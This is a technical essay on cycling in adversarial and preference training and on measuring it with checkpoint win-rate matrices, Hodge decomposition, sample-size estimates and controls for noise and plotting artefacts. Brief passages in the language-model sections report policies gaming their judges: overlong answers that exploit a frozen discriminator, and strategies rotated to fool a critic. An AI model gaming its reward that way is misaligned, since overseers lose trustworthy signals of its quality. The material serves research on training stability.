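In the Dirac-GAN, the relativistic loss produces the same rotation as the ordinary loss. Huang and colleagues prove that a slope penalty on either real or generated data is enough for training to converge near the equilibrium. But in their test on images of three stacked digits, training with a penalty on real data alone diverged quickly, whatever the penalty's strength. Early in training, the generated images look nothing like the real ones, so a penalty on real images has little effect on how the discriminator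 responds to generated ones.

Training was stable with both penalties. With the ordinary loss, the generator produced 693 of the 1,000 digit combinations, and with the relativistic loss it produced all of them. On a standard set of 256-pixel faces, R3GAN reached a Fréchet inception distance of 2.75 (lower is better), compared with 3.78 for StyleGAN2, a leading earlier GAN. R3GAN has not yet been tested on large-scale text-to-image generation.

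### What changes when the judge learns

Apart from the sign of the scores, the relativistic loss is the Bradley-Terry loss used in preference training, applied to comparisons that the real sample always wins. The discriminator is therefore a reward model, and at any moment its preferences form a ranking. If training froze the discriminator, the generator would move toward the samples with the best scores. The generator circles because the discriminator's ranking changes in response to it.

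Several recent methods train language models this way. Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, trained a student model to imitate GPT-5 Chat, using a discriminator that compares the teacher's answers with the student's. They show that a fully trained discriminator gives an answer $y$ the score

$$\log\frac{\tau(y)}{q(y)}+\text{constant},$$

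where $\tau(y)$ is here the teacher's probability of giving that answer, and $q(y)$ is its probability in the student answers used to train the discriminator.

With this formula, we can work out when the chase rotates. Suppose that in each round the discriminator moves a fraction $k$ of the way from its current scores to the ideal ones for the current student. The student then multiplies the probability of each answer by $e^{\eta\cdot\text{score}}$, with $\eta$ below 1. If $k=1$, the log-ratio between student and teacher shrinks by a factor of $1-\eta$ per round, and the student goes straight to the teacher. But if

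$$k<\frac{4\eta}{(1+\eta)^2},$$

the discriminator lags too far behind, and the student circles on its way in. With $\eta=0.5$, that happens whenever $k$ is below 0.89. At $k=0.1$, a lap takes 28 rounds and leaves 23% of the swing. The student's log would show a damped oscillation, although the only data are the answers of one teacher.

A real discriminator can also forget what it learned earlier. Ma and colleagues describe a student that switches from made-up answers to unhelpful refusals. A discriminator that sees only the latest answers stops learning about the made-up ones, so the student can go back to them later. To prevent this, they fill half of each discriminator batch with comparisons from earlier rounds. The discriminator's accuracy on fresh answers fell below chance six times in a run without the older comparisons and once with them.

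Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, report behaviour closer to an actual cycle. They trained one language model both as a policy that writes answers and as a critic that picks out the expert's answer from a pair. The policy learned to rotate through a fixed set of strategies for fooling the critic, so they took half of the critic's examples from earlier rounds. Training was then stable on arithmetic puzzles and mathematics problems, but on poetry the rewards still oscillated, even as performance on held-out prompts rose overall.

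They ask whether the poetry oscillations might reflect real ambiguity, such as several equally good styles. Ambiguity could explain why the policy can change without getting worse, but not why it keeps changing. The changing critic seems a better explanation for that, because the training data contain expert poems and no human comparisons between styles.

Old data helped in both of these projects, whereas old discriminators made results worse for Metz and colleagues. This is probably because the language-model projects used old answers to train a single up-to-date judge, so the judge retained what it had learned about past strategies and no outdated judge contributed to the rewards.

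Freezing the judge removes the cycle, but the model may then drift steadily toward answers that exploit the judge. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) compares a frozen discriminator with one that trains alongside the student. After about 300 steps, the student trained against the frozen discriminator was exploiting it with excessively long answers of up to 1,300 tokens. The student whose discriminator kept training showed no such behaviour over thousands of steps.

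The possible explanations for a cycle depend on what kind of judge the run used.

| Judge | Could the judge's own changes cause the cycle? | Could circular preferences cause it? |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen pairwise preference model | No | Yes |
| Frozen reward model | No | No, apart from the small rotating part that IPO can see in a ranking |
| Reward model refitted each round to new human comparisons | Yes, if it forgets older answers | Yes, through the changing fit |
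| Discriminator trained against the policy | Yes | Not needed |
| The policy itself, as in self-rewarding training | Yes, because training the answers also changes the grades | Not within a round |

One experiment is to resume training from a checkpoint with the judge frozen. If the cycle continues, the judge's learning isn't what sustains it.

If the cycle stops, the result is harder to interpret. Suppose people's preferences are circular, and the developer refits a reward model each round to their comparisons of the latest answers. The scores then change as the policy moves, and the run cycles for the same reason as iterative DPO. Freezing the reward model would stop the cycle, because a frozen reward model can only rank answers in a fixed order. The developer might then blame the retraining, even though the preference data was circular. A safer version of the experiment trains one pairwise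 preference model, which can represent circular preferences, on the comparisons from all rounds and freezes that model instead.

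## Which measurements from a training run would reveal a cycle?

Freezing the judge or strengthening the penalty can help explain a cycle, but someone has to notice the cycle first. The metrics developers usually log are poor tools for detecting one, because most of them compare the policy only with recent versions of itself.

### What the usual logs show

The three-style run gives an idea of what to expect. Suppose that short answers average 100 words, friendly ones 200 and thorough ones 400.

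| Round | Short / thorough / friendly | Win rate over previous checkpoint | KL from starting policy | Mean length (words) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 / 20 / 20 | | 0 | 180 |
| 3 | 32 / 60 / 8 | 52.3% | 0.38 | 288 |
| 5 | 9 / 74 / 17 | 51.8% | 0.76 | 338 |
| 7 | 3 / 46 / 51 | 53.5% | 0.76 | 288 |
| 10 | 9 / 5 / 86 | 51.7% | 1.00 | 202 |
| 13 | 61 / 1 / 38 | 54.5% | 0.23 | 140 |

The win rate over the previous checkpoint is the most common measure of progress, but here it is the most misleading. It stays above 51% in every round and is highest in the last. If the thirteen gains added up, the final checkpoint would beat the starting policy 83% of the time, but it wins only 47%.

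*S-SPPO* (2026), a variant of Wu and colleagues' self-play method, used win rate to choose checkpoints. In each of three rounds, it kept the checkpoint with the highest average win rate on held-out prompts, as judged by PairRM. This is a sensible way to choose a checkpoint, but it won't reveal a cycle if the opponents are recent versions of the same policy, because each new checkpoint in a cycling run still beats the ones just before it.

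The training loss also does little to reveal a cycle. When the reference is refreshed every round, the policy starts each round equal to its reference, so the *reward margin* (the gap between the scores that training implicitly gives to winners and losers) restarts at zero. The IPO loss therefore restarts at $(1/2\tau)^2$, or 6.25 in this run, and ends each round between 5.8 and 6.1. The end-of-round loss is lowest when two styles share most of the probability. This happens three times per lap, so a developer who counted each dip as a full lap would get the period wrong.

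The KL divergence helps reveal a cycle only if it is measured from a fixed policy. Measured from a refreshed reference, it shows the size of the last step, which is between 0.03 and 0.11 here. Measured from the starting policy, it climbs to 1.0 and then drops to 0.23, and that drop is the best hint in the ordinary logs that the policy is returning toward its start. But the divergence doesn't show which way the policy has moved. It is 0.76 in both round 5 and round 7, although the policy changed a lot in between.

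Mean length has the same weakness. It is 288 words both in round 3, when most answers are thorough, and in round 7, when thorough and friendly answers are about equally common. Length can also reverse direction without a cycle. *SPIRAL* (2025) trained a language model by self-play on tic-tac-toe, a simplified poker and a negotiation game. The model's reasoning per move fell from 4,061 tokens to 1,609 and then rose to 2,032, while its win rate against a fixed opponent, Gemini 2.0 Flash, rose from 12.5% to 67.4%.

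The same log includes self-play win rates, which ended at 62.4% for player one and 37.6% for player two. Since the same model plays both sides, these rates measure the advantage of being player one. In preference training, the two sides are symmetric, so the self-play win rate would always be 50%.

### Comparing every checkpoint with every other

Researchers who evolve competing programs encountered this problem decades ago. Cartlidge and Bullock (2004), in *Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots*, call plots of scores against current opponents "effectively meaningless" as evidence of progress, because the opponents change too. In 1995, Cliff and Miller had proposed saving the best individual from every generation, playing it against the opponents of all earlier generations, and plotting the results as a shaded grid.

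For preference training, the equivalent is the *checkpoint win-rate matrix*, the table of win rates between every pair of checkpoints under one fixed judge. The judge has to be one the run trained on, since the win rates under another judge may not form a cycle. If the judge changed during training, the developer has to pick one version for the whole table.

One row of the matrix is enough to expose the three-style run.

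| Opponent (checkpoint) | 12 | 10 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate of checkpoint 13 | 54.5% | 59.5% | 57.2% | 50.3% | 46.6% | 45.6% | 47.0% |

In a cycle, the final checkpoint beats its recent predecessors but loses to older ones. If training were making steady progress, the final checkpoint would do at least as well against older checkpoints as against recent ones. In a grid of results for every pair of checkpoints, a regular cycle produces diagonal bands of wins and losses.

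Cartlidge and Bullock examined 22 published plots and found none with regular bands. Eight showed smooth progress, four were nearly uniform, and ten were a patchwork of irregular rectangles, which they call *tartan*.

To find out what a tartan plot means, they evolved populations of rock-paper-scissors players. When a player was just three probabilities, the populations cycled about every 40 generations and the plot had clear bands. When a player was a small program whose moves depended on its opponent's, the populations still cycled, but irregularly, and the plot was tartan. The plot was also tartan when they removed selection, so that the programs drifted at random. A tartan plot therefore can't distinguish cycling from drift without further evidence about the order of the strategies.

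### Separating progress from circling

A run can improve and cycle at the same time, so a useful measurement has to separate the two. *Statistical Ranking and Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2008) describes a way to do this for any table of pairwise margins. Here a margin is the win rate minus 50%, in percentage points.

Suppose checkpoint M2 beats M1 by 6 points and M3 beats M2 by 6. Everything depends on how M3 does against M1.

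| | Steady progress | Mixture | Pure cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| M2 over M1 | +6 | +6 | +6 |
| M3 over M2 | +6 | +6 | +6 |
| M3 over M1 | +12 | +3 | −6 |
| Loop sum | 0 | 9 | 18 |
| Cyclic part of each margin | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Score-like part of the three margins | 6, 6, 12 | 3, 3, 6 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Cyclic share of squared margins | 0% | 33% | 100% |

The *loop sum* adds the margins from M1 to M2, M2 to M3, and M3 back to M1. In the mixture it is 6 + 6 − 3 = 9. If each margin were the difference between two checkpoints' scores, the margins would cancel and the sum would be zero. The method subtracts a third of the sum, 3 points, from each margin. This leaves 3, 3 and −6, which fit scores of −3, 0 and 3 for M1, M2 and M3.

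Summed over all pairs, the squares of the two parts add up to the squares of the original margins. In the mixture, the squared margins total 36 + 36 + 9 = 81, and the cyclic part contributes 3 × 9 = 27, or a third.

For a larger table, use of the same score subtraction that corrected the settling condition for iterative IPO works with checkpoints in place of answers. Each checkpoint's score is its average margin across all checkpoints, including a margin of zero against itself. If some pairs are missing, the scores are calculated with a least-squares fit instead. Subtracting the difference between two checkpoints' scores from their margin leaves a remainder. Jiang and colleagues treat the size of the remainder across the table as a "certificate of reliability" for the ranking, with a smaller remainder making the scores more trustworthy.

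Comparing only consecutive checkpoints can't reveal a cycle, because a chain of checkpoints contains no loop and some set of scores always fits it perfectly, whatever the policy did. Comparing the last checkpoint with the first closes the chain. In the three-style run, this extra comparison reveals a loop sum of 36 points. Xu, Xiong and colleagues (2017), in *HodgeRank with Information Maximization for Crowdsourced Pairwise Ranking Aggregation*, explain that long loops break down into triangles once enough triangles have all three comparisons.

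### A cyclic part is not yet a circle

In the mixture, M3 beats M1 and M2, and M2 beats M1, so the checkpoints have a clear order despite the cyclic part. *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (Singh and Davidov, 2024) works out when the cyclic part is large enough to break the order. For three items with evenly spaced scores, M1 beats M3 only if the cyclic part is more than twice the gap between neighbouring scores, which puts the cyclic share above two thirds.

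A cyclic part below that level may mean only that the margins aren't additive. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) argues that real games are often transitive without being additive. *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating* (2023) warns that some standard methods can describe a fully transitive game using cyclic components alone.

The cyclic share also depends on the scale used to measure the margins. In the earlier Bradley-Terry example, it is 5% when calculated from the win rates of 88%, 88% and 98%. On the log-odds scale, the margins are 2, 2 and 4, and the cyclic share is zero. *Principal Trade-off Analysis* (2022) allows either scale, while *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018), a paper on comparing game-playing agents, uses log-odds.

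Neither percentages nor log-odds are always the right scale for measuring cycles between checkpoints. If the judge's preference probabilities between answers are additive, the win rates between policies are too, and the cyclic part is zero in percentages. But a policy is a mixture of answers, and averaging over them can create a cyclic part in log-odds even when the judge follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly. I'd calculate the split on both scales and distrust a cyclic part that appears on only one.

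Policies that mix several answers can form a true loop even when the judge ranks all answers consistently. Suppose answers are numbered 1 to 9 and the judge always prefers the higher number. One policy picks at random from answers 2, 4 and 9, a second from 1, 6 and 8, and a third from 3, 5 and 7. The first policy beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each with probability 5/9. A loop between checkpoints therefore doesn't prove that the judge's own preferences are circular.

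### How many comparisons does it take?

The cyclic share means little without an estimate of the noise. If three checkpoints were identical, sampling error would still produce small random margins between them, and on average a third of the margins' total squared size would be cyclic, the same share as in the worked example. With 20 identical checkpoints, the expected share is 90%, because most of the ways 190 margins can vary don't fit any set of scores.

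The loop sum is easier to test. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a sample-size formula for comparing language models, based on the difference to detect, the acceptable rate of false alarms and the *power*, which is the chance of detecting a real difference. For independent win-or-lose comparisons, a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power, it comes to

$$n\approx\frac{7.84\,v}{\delta^2},$$

where $\delta$ is the effect to detect and $v$ is the variance from one comparison of each pair involved. For a single win rate near 50%, $v$ is 0.25. Detecting a 55% win rate therefore takes about 784 comparisons.

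If each checkpoint in a loop of three beats the next by 5 points, the loop sum is 15 points. This sum has three times the variance of a single margin because it adds three margins, but it is also three times as large. The number of comparisons needed per pair is proportional to the variance divided by the square of the effect, so it falls to a third of what a single 5-point margin would need, or about 261 per pair and 784 in total. The mixture in the worked example has a loop sum of 9 points and needs about 730 per pair.

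These figures are for well-chosen checkpoints. On a circular orbit around the Nash policy, the margin between two checkpoints is proportional to the sine of the angle between them. The next table compares the first, middle and last checkpoints of a stretch of the run, using an orbit whose largest loop sum is 15 points.

| Stretch of the lap | Loop sum (points) | Comparisons needed per pair |
|---|---|---|
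| 30° | 0.1 | 5.7 million |
| 60° | 0.8 | 98,000 |
| 120° | 5.0 | 2,400 |
| 180° | 11.5 | 440 |
| 240° | 15.0 | 261 |
| 360° | 0 | No number is enough |

For short stretches, the loop sum grows with the cube of the angle, so halving the stretch multiplies the required comparisons by about 64. Three rounds of the earlier 37-round cycle cover only about 30°, too little to reveal the loop with any realistic number of comparisons. A long run can also miss the cycle, as the last row shows, because after exactly one lap the first and last checkpoints are the same and the loop sum is zero. The best choice is three checkpoints about a third of a lap apart. In the three-style run, checkpoints 0, 5 and 10 need about 136 comparisons per pair, while checkpoints 0, 1 and 2 would need about 350,000.

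### Shared prompts and repeated searches

Reusing prompts across comparisons can make a test stronger or weaker. Suppose each checkpoint writes one answer to every prompt, and the judge compares all three answers in pairs. If its votes on a prompt fit a ranking, they can't form a cycle, so that prompt's loop sum is always plus or minus 50 points. The variance is then a third of what it would be with separate prompts for each pair, and about 87 prompts give the same precision as 261. The saving shrinks if the judge's votes on single prompts often don't fit a ranking.

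Sampling several answers to each prompt from the same checkpoints increases the number of comparisons needed. If a checkpoint wins once on an easy prompt, it will probably win again, so repeats add less information than new prompts would. With four comparisons per prompt and a correlation of 0.3 between them, detecting a 55% win rate takes about 1,490 comparisons instead of 784. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, accounts for this by resampling whole groups of related results when it calculates uncertainty.

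A judge that favours the answer it sees first can also produce a nonzero loop sum. Suppose three checkpoints are identical, the judge always sees the newer one's answer first, and it picks the first answer 59% of the time. All three margins are then 9 points in favour of the newer checkpoint, and the loop sum is 9, as in the worked example. Judging each pair in both orders and averaging the results removes this effect. Xu and colleagues' version of the split has a separate component for position bias.

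Testing every triple in a matrix can also turn up loops by chance. Twenty checkpoints contain 1,140 triples, so at a 5% false-alarm rate we should expect about 57 spurious loops. The simplest correction divides the 5% by the number of triples, which raises the number of comparisons needed per pair to detect a 15-point loop from 261 to about 810. *evalci* offers less severe corrections for comparisons between pairs of models. Choosing the triple in advance, based on the predicted period of the cycle, requires even fewer comparisons.

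Singh and Davidov use a single test for the whole table, which checks whether the remainder after fitting scores is larger than noise would produce. The test doesn't identify which checkpoints form the loop. Their theory is for measurements on a continuous scale. For counts of wins and losses, *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) provides a statistical model that separates scores from loops.

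### Has the policy come back?

A loop in the matrix of checkpoint comparisons shows that later checkpoints lose to earlier ones, or beat them by less than expected. Cycling also requires the policy to return to earlier behaviors in the same order each time, so a drifting policy that happens to repeat a behavior is not cycling.

The most direct way to measure whether a policy has returned to an earlier state is the *divergence between distant checkpoints*. To estimate the KL divergence from checkpoint 13 to checkpoint 0, a developer samples answers from checkpoint 13 and averages the difference in their log-probabilities under the two models. In a cycle, the divergence from any one checkpoint rises and then falls. However, small changes in a language model's wording also add up, so the divergence could keep growing even if the policy returned to short answers.

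*Fixed opponents* avoid this problem, because only differences that affect the judge's choices change the win rate. In the three-style run, the win rate against an opponent that always gives short answers peaks at 62% in round 4. Against one that always gives thorough answers, it peaks at 66% in round 9, and against one that is always friendly, it is still rising in round 13. A single rise and fall against one opponent could have other causes, but peaks at different times in a fixed order are much stronger evidence of rotation.

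In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4.1 mini to evolve programs for Core War, a game in which programs try to crash each other inside a simulated computer. They described each program's behaviour by its results against 317 human-written programs, and tracked how quickly those results changed from round to round. The change slowed over the rounds, as expected if the programs were settling. Across 96 independent runs, the programs' behaviour became more alike while their source code stayed as varied as before. A language model's win rates against a few dozen fixed opponents would serve the same purpose. Two checkpoints with similar win rates against each opponent would count as a return even if their outputs were worded differently.

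*Recurring answer styles* show the order of events. Cartlidge and Bullock marked each generation in which one population's best player mostly chose paper or the other's mostly chose rock. In the irregular cycle, whenever rock appeared in one population, paper followed in the other, although on two of eight occasions paper appeared without rock before it. Under random drift, the marks had no order.

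A developer could do the same by classifying a sample of answers each round and recording which style leads. With three styles, a random change of leader is equally likely to go either way round the circle. Six changes in a row in the same direction, or two full laps, would happen by chance about 3% of the time. The test works only if the developer chooses the styles before looking at the run, because a developer who tries enough categories will find some that alternate.

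*Autocorrelation* is the correlation between a series and itself shifted by some number of rounds. For a regular cycle, it peaks when the shift equals the length of the cycle. If a cycle takes 12 rounds, two cycles of data give a peak of at most about 0.5, while the autocorrelation of independent noise stays within ±0.4 95% of the time. Three cycles are more convincing because the peak rises to 0.67 and the noise range narrows to ±0.33. Any steady trend, such as growing response length, has to be removed from the series before computing the autocorrelation.

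| Measure | Laps needed | Rounds at 12 per lap | Rounds at 37 per lap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop between three checkpoints | Two thirds | 8 | 25 |
| Divergence from an early checkpoint | One | 12 | 37 |
| Peaks against different fixed opponents | One | 12 | 37 |
| Order of answer styles | Two | 24 | 74 |
| Autocorrelation | Three | 36 | 111 |

Two-dimensional plots of the policy's path can show curves and loops that come from the plotting method, so a loop in such a plot is not enough to show that the policy is cycling.

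### Who has made such comparisons?

In *Skill Rating for Generative Models*, Olsson, Bhupatiraju and colleagues (2018) saved 20 checkpoints from one GAN training run on photographs of house numbers and tested every generator against every discriminator. Later generators generally did better, and the average win rate tracked progress about as well as a standard image-quality score.

To save computation, they then left out matches between checkpoints far apart in the run. A chess-style skill rating still tracked the improvement, but the average win rate no longer did. This shortcut would be a mistake when looking for a cycle, because matches between distant checkpoints close the large loops. Chess-style ratings also give each checkpoint a single number, and *Re-evaluating Evaluation* points out that they ignore the cyclic part of the results.

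Kumar and colleagues counted loops directly, as triples of round winners in which the first beat the second, the second beat the third and the third beat the first. The total fell by 77% when each new program had to beat the last ten winners instead of only the latest. This is good evidence that training against old opponents reduces circularity. However, the count doesn't depend on the order in which the winners appeared, so it measures how circular the results are but can't show whether the run itself cycled.

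*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) describes an earlier proposal that real games, including Go and StarCraft II, combine one strong dimension of skill with weaker cyclic ones. If preference training is similar, early progress could hide a cycle that begins later. Splitting the matrix for the later rounds separately would then show the cycle more clearly than a single split for the whole run.

Reports on preference training more often give benchmark scores for each round than comparisons between checkpoints. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* reports four scores over three rounds, averaged over three training runs. INPO's score on Arena-Hard, which compares answers with those of a fixed model, fell from 52.4% to 50.8% in the last round. Without comparisons between the checkpoints, we can't tell whether the policy returned to earlier behavior or moved to new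 behavior that scores lower on the benchmark.

### What to save

Most of these measurements can wait until a run has finished, provided that the developer kept the following:

- The weights of the starting model and of every checkpoint. If storage is tight, at least six evenly spaced checkpoints per expected lap.
- About 800 held-out prompts and every checkpoint's answers to them, with the sampling settings. The answers are enough for a win-rate matrix even if the weights are gone.
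- A frozen copy of the judge, including its instructions. If the judge changes during the run, a copy from each round.
- The judge's raw verdict on every comparison, in both orders, with its probability if it gives one.
- Answers to the same prompts from several fixed opponents with clearly different styles.
- The training comparisons from each round, along with the step strength, reference refresh and on-policy share, which are needed to predict the period.

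For a run with 12 checkpoints, a full matrix with 261 comparisons per pair takes about 17,000 comparisons, or twice that with both orders.

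## What else makes a training run go up and down?

The peaks, reversals and loops that a cycle produces also appear in runs where no preferences are circular. Some are artifacts of the scoring or plotting, and the policy isn't cycling. Others are real movements of the policy caused by the training schedule, old data or steps that are too large.

### Noise in the scores

Suppose twelve checkpoints are equally good, and a developer scores each one on a fresh sample of prompts. Of any three neighbouring scores, the middle one has a two-thirds chance of being the highest or the lowest. The curve will therefore change direction about seven times in twelve rounds, with peaks three rounds apart on average.

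Noise can also make steady progress look like a zigzag. If each checkpoint is compared with a fixed opponent 400 times, a checkpoint whose true win rate is one percentage point higher than its predecessor's will look worse 39% of the time.

Smoothing the curve can make pure noise look much more like a cycle. A five-round moving average of random scores, for example, rises through its mean about once every ten rounds.

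A developer can check whether a swing is only noise by scoring every checkpoint on two separate sets of prompts. A real swing will appear in both curves, whereas the noise in the two curves will be unrelated.

### Rhythms in the training schedule

Wu and colleagues used three portions of prompts. If a longer run went through them repeatedly in the same order, differences between the portions would create a pattern that repeats every three rounds.

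Suppose the portions have target lengths of 300, 200 and 100 words, and each round moves the policy's average length halfway to the current target. The average then settles into a loop of 229, 214 and 157 words. If each round moves it only a quarter of the way, the swing shrinks from 71 words to 30, but the pattern still repeats every three rounds.

Learning-rate restarts also make scores rise and fall in a regular cycle. Some schedules lower the learning rate gradually, then raise it sharply and start again. Near a good solution, randomness in the updates keeps the policy jittering. The size of the jitter grows roughly with the square root of the learning rate, so a tenfold increase in the rate about triples the jitter. Scores therefore drop after each restart and recover as the rate falls.

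A change of judge usually causes a single reversal. If a developer switches at round 6 from grading instructions that reward detail to ones that reward brevity, average length will rise until then and fall afterwards. Switching back to the old instructions would make the result look like a full cycle. The same can happen without the developer's knowledge if the judge is a commercial model that its provider updates.

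If only the evaluation judge changed, rescoring the saved answers with one frozen judge removes the reversal. If the training judge changed too, the policy itself reversed direction, so the reversal remains after rescoring. The developer would then have to resume training from round 6 with the old judge.

### Data from an older policy

People take time to compare answers, and large training systems often generate new answers while still training on earlier ones. So the policy may learn from comparisons of answers it wrote several rounds ago.

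Suppose the judge likes answers of about 200 words best, so its preferences form a ranking. The policy's answers average 300 words at first, and each round removes half of the excess length found in the data. With fresh data, the average falls to 250, then 225, and approaches 200 without passing it.

If the data are two rounds old, the average answer length falls to 200 words by round 2, but the comparisons still come from 300-word answers, so training still pushes the policy toward shorter answers. The average drops to 125 words by round 4, then climbs to 256 by round 10. The swings repeat about every 11 rounds, and their size roughly halves each time. Longer delays or stronger corrections can keep them going indefinitely.

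### Overshooting without circular payoffs

In a *congestion game*, an option gets worse as more players choose it, like a road in heavy traffic. Every congestion game has a *potential function*, a single quantity that falls whenever one player switches to a better option. If players switch one at a time, and only to better options, their choices can't cycle, because the potential falls with every switch and so can't return to its starting value.

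Palaiopanos, Panageas and Piliouras (2017), in *Multiplicative Weights Update with Constant Step-Size in Congestion Games*, proved that learning can cycle in these games anyway if the players update at the same time with large, constant steps. Their simplest example has two drivers and two roads. Each driver pays 1 if they share a road and ½ if they don't. Both take the first road with the same probability $x$, and multiplicative weights updates it by

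$$\log\frac{x'}{1-x'}=\log\frac{x}{1-x}-\eta\left(x-\tfrac12\right).$$

With $\eta=10$ and a start at 60%, the probability goes to 36%, 70%, 24%, 81%, 16% and 85%, then settles into a cycle between about 14% and 86%. Both drivers move away from the crowded road, so they crowd the other one instead.

Near an even split, each round multiplies the deviation by $1-\eta/4$, which is −1.5 here. The minus sign means the drivers overshoot, and the swings grow because 1.5 is greater than 1. If $\eta$ is below 8, the swings shrink.

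In another example, the second road costs 40% more and the step is larger. Palaiopanos and colleagues proved that this game has cycles of every length. They also proved that it has *chaos*, meaning that from infinitely many starting points, the probability never settles into any cycle. So a style of answer that returns every three rounds doesn't prove that three styles beat one another in a circle.

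A small change to the rule prevents all of this. The players multiply each option's probability by one minus a constant times its cost, instead of by an exponential of the cost. As long as these factors stay positive, the expected potential falls every round until the players reach a fixed point. In the two-road example, near the even split, the new rule behaves like the old one with $\eta=4$ and removes a small deviation almost completely in one round.

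The proofs of cycles and chaos assume that both drivers start with identical probabilities. If their starting probabilities differ even slightly, the gap between their log-odds grows every round and they end up on different roads. In self-play, both sides are always the same policy, so the identical case is the relevant one for preference training.

Preference training would also need a payoff that falls as an answer becomes more common. A bonus for unusual answers has this effect, and so does a judge that trains against the policy's latest habits. A fixed pairwise judge doesn't, and under exact iterative IPO it can't make the policy alternate between two positions, whatever the step size. Suppose the policy did alternate between $p$ and $q$. Subtracting one update from the other gives

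$$(1+\alpha)(\log p-\log q)=\beta\lambda A(q-p)+\text{constant}.$$

Multiplying each answer's entry by $p-q$ and summing over answers makes the right side zero, because $A$ is skew-symmetric. The left side becomes $1+\alpha$ times the sum of the KL divergences in both directions, which is zero only if $p=q$. A metric that reliably goes up in one round and down in the next therefore points to a cause other than circular preferences.

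The step size at which training becomes unstable depends on the scale of the payoffs. *Follow-the-Regularized-Leader Routes to Chaos in Routing Games* (2021) proves that learning becomes unstable at any fixed learning rate, however small, once there is enough traffic. Similarly, multiplying all the rewards by ten has the same effect as making the step size ten times larger.

### Loops that come from the plot

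Developers often use *principal component analysis* (PCA) to plot a training run in two dimensions. PCA finds the direction in which the run's position varies most, then the direction at right angles to it in which the position varies next most, and so on. The plot shows the run's position along two of these directions.

A *random walk*, in which every step goes in a random direction, also makes smooth curves in such a plot. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, proved that for a long walk of $n$ steps in many dimensions, the position along component $k$ at step $t$ approaches

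$$\sqrt{\frac{2v_k}{n}}\,\cos\left(\frac{\pi k t}{n}\right),\qquad v_k=\frac{1}{2\left[1-\cos(\pi k/n)\right]}.$$

The first component traces half a cosine wave over the whole run, the second a full wave, and the third a wave and a half. Plotting one of these waves against another gives a *Lissajous curve*. For the first two components, the curve is a parabola, so the run seems to go out, turn and come back. These two components also contain about 76% of the variance, which makes the plot look like a faithful summary of the run.

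Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein tested the formula by simulating a random walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions, and the curves matched almost perfectly. The path crosses itself in the plot of the second component against the third, at around steps 167 and 833 according to the formula. In the full space, those two positions are about 26 step lengths apart, compared with 32 for the start and end of the walk. If a policy followed such a path, the plot would make it seem to have returned to an earlier point when it was actually far away.

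They also trained ResNet-50, an image classifier, and plots from the middle of its training strongly resembled those of a random walk. *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023) discusses a similar finding from neuroscience, where PCA produces oscillating components from data that change smoothly without oscillating.

Other plotting methods have the same problem. Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, used t-SNE to plot checkpoints of Pythia, a family of language models. The later checkpoints of one model seemed to follow a spiral, which the researchers attributed mainly to the plotting method because the spiral's period grew when they raised a setting that controls how many neighbours t-SNE considers.

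*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) warns that turning points in PCA plots may be artefacts and relies on one only because a separate measure of the model's loss shows the same trend. *Progressive Cramming* (2026), a paper on compressing text into a few vectors, suggests a useful control, which is to compare the run's real path with a random walk that takes steps of the same sizes in shuffled order and random directions.

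The distances between checkpoints in the full space are a better guide than the plot. In a random walk, the squared distance from a checkpoint grows in proportion to the number of steps, whereas in a cycle it falls again. A distance that only levels off isn't enough to show a cycle. Kishino and colleagues found that late in Pythia's training, doubling the number of steps between two checkpoints raised the KL divergence between them by only about 15%, but the models' behaviour was changing very slowly, not returning to an earlier state.

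### Damped cycles that noise keeps alive

Circular preferences can also make the policy spiral inward toward a resting point, where it would settle if training used exact win rates. When each round uses a limited sample of comparisons, sampling errors keep pushing the policy away from that point, and each push starts another spiral. This irregular oscillation is called a *quasi-cycle*.

*Intrinsic noise in game dynamical learning* (Galla, 2009) studied this in rock-paper-scissors. Two players observed a batch of each other's moves before every update and gradually forgot earlier payoffs. This forgetting has the same effect as keeping part of the reference policy fixed, and the multipliers near equilibrium have the same form as in Chen and colleagues' model of iterative IPO.

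In one experiment, the players forgot 1% of their accumulated payoffs at each update. Based on the multipliers, each lap around the equilibrium should take 108 updates and reduce the swing to 41% of its previous size. With exact information, the players would therefore approach the equilibrium within a few laps, but with batches of ten moves, they kept circling it.

The size of the swings depends on how weak the damping is. If each round multiplies a swing by $\rho$, the typical swing is

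$$\frac{\text{noise from one round}}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}}.$$

In Galla's example, this makes the swing nearly eight times the noise from a single update. In the three-style example with a half-fixed reference, the swing is only about 1.5 times the noise, so a quasi-cycle there would be hard to notice. *Evolutionary dynamics, intrinsic noise and cycles of co-operation* (2010) likewise finds the largest swings just on the stable side of the threshold where steady cycles begin.

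A method that has been proven to converge can still produce quasi-cycles. In *Effects of noise on convergent game learning dynamics*, Sanders, Galla and Shapiro (2011) studied a method that pulls each player's current strategy toward a running average of their past ones, much like the second anchor in Nash Prox. In matching pennies, the method converges when the players know each other's strategies, but quasi-cycles appeared when the players had to estimate those strategies from observed moves.

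*Oscillatory Dynamics in Rock-Paper-Scissors Games with Mutations* (2009) calls such cycles "phase-forgetting", because random pushes gradually change their timing. In a long record from Galla's example, the autocorrelation would be about 0.41 after one lap, 0.17 after two and 0.07 after three. A steady cycle would stay regular for much longer.

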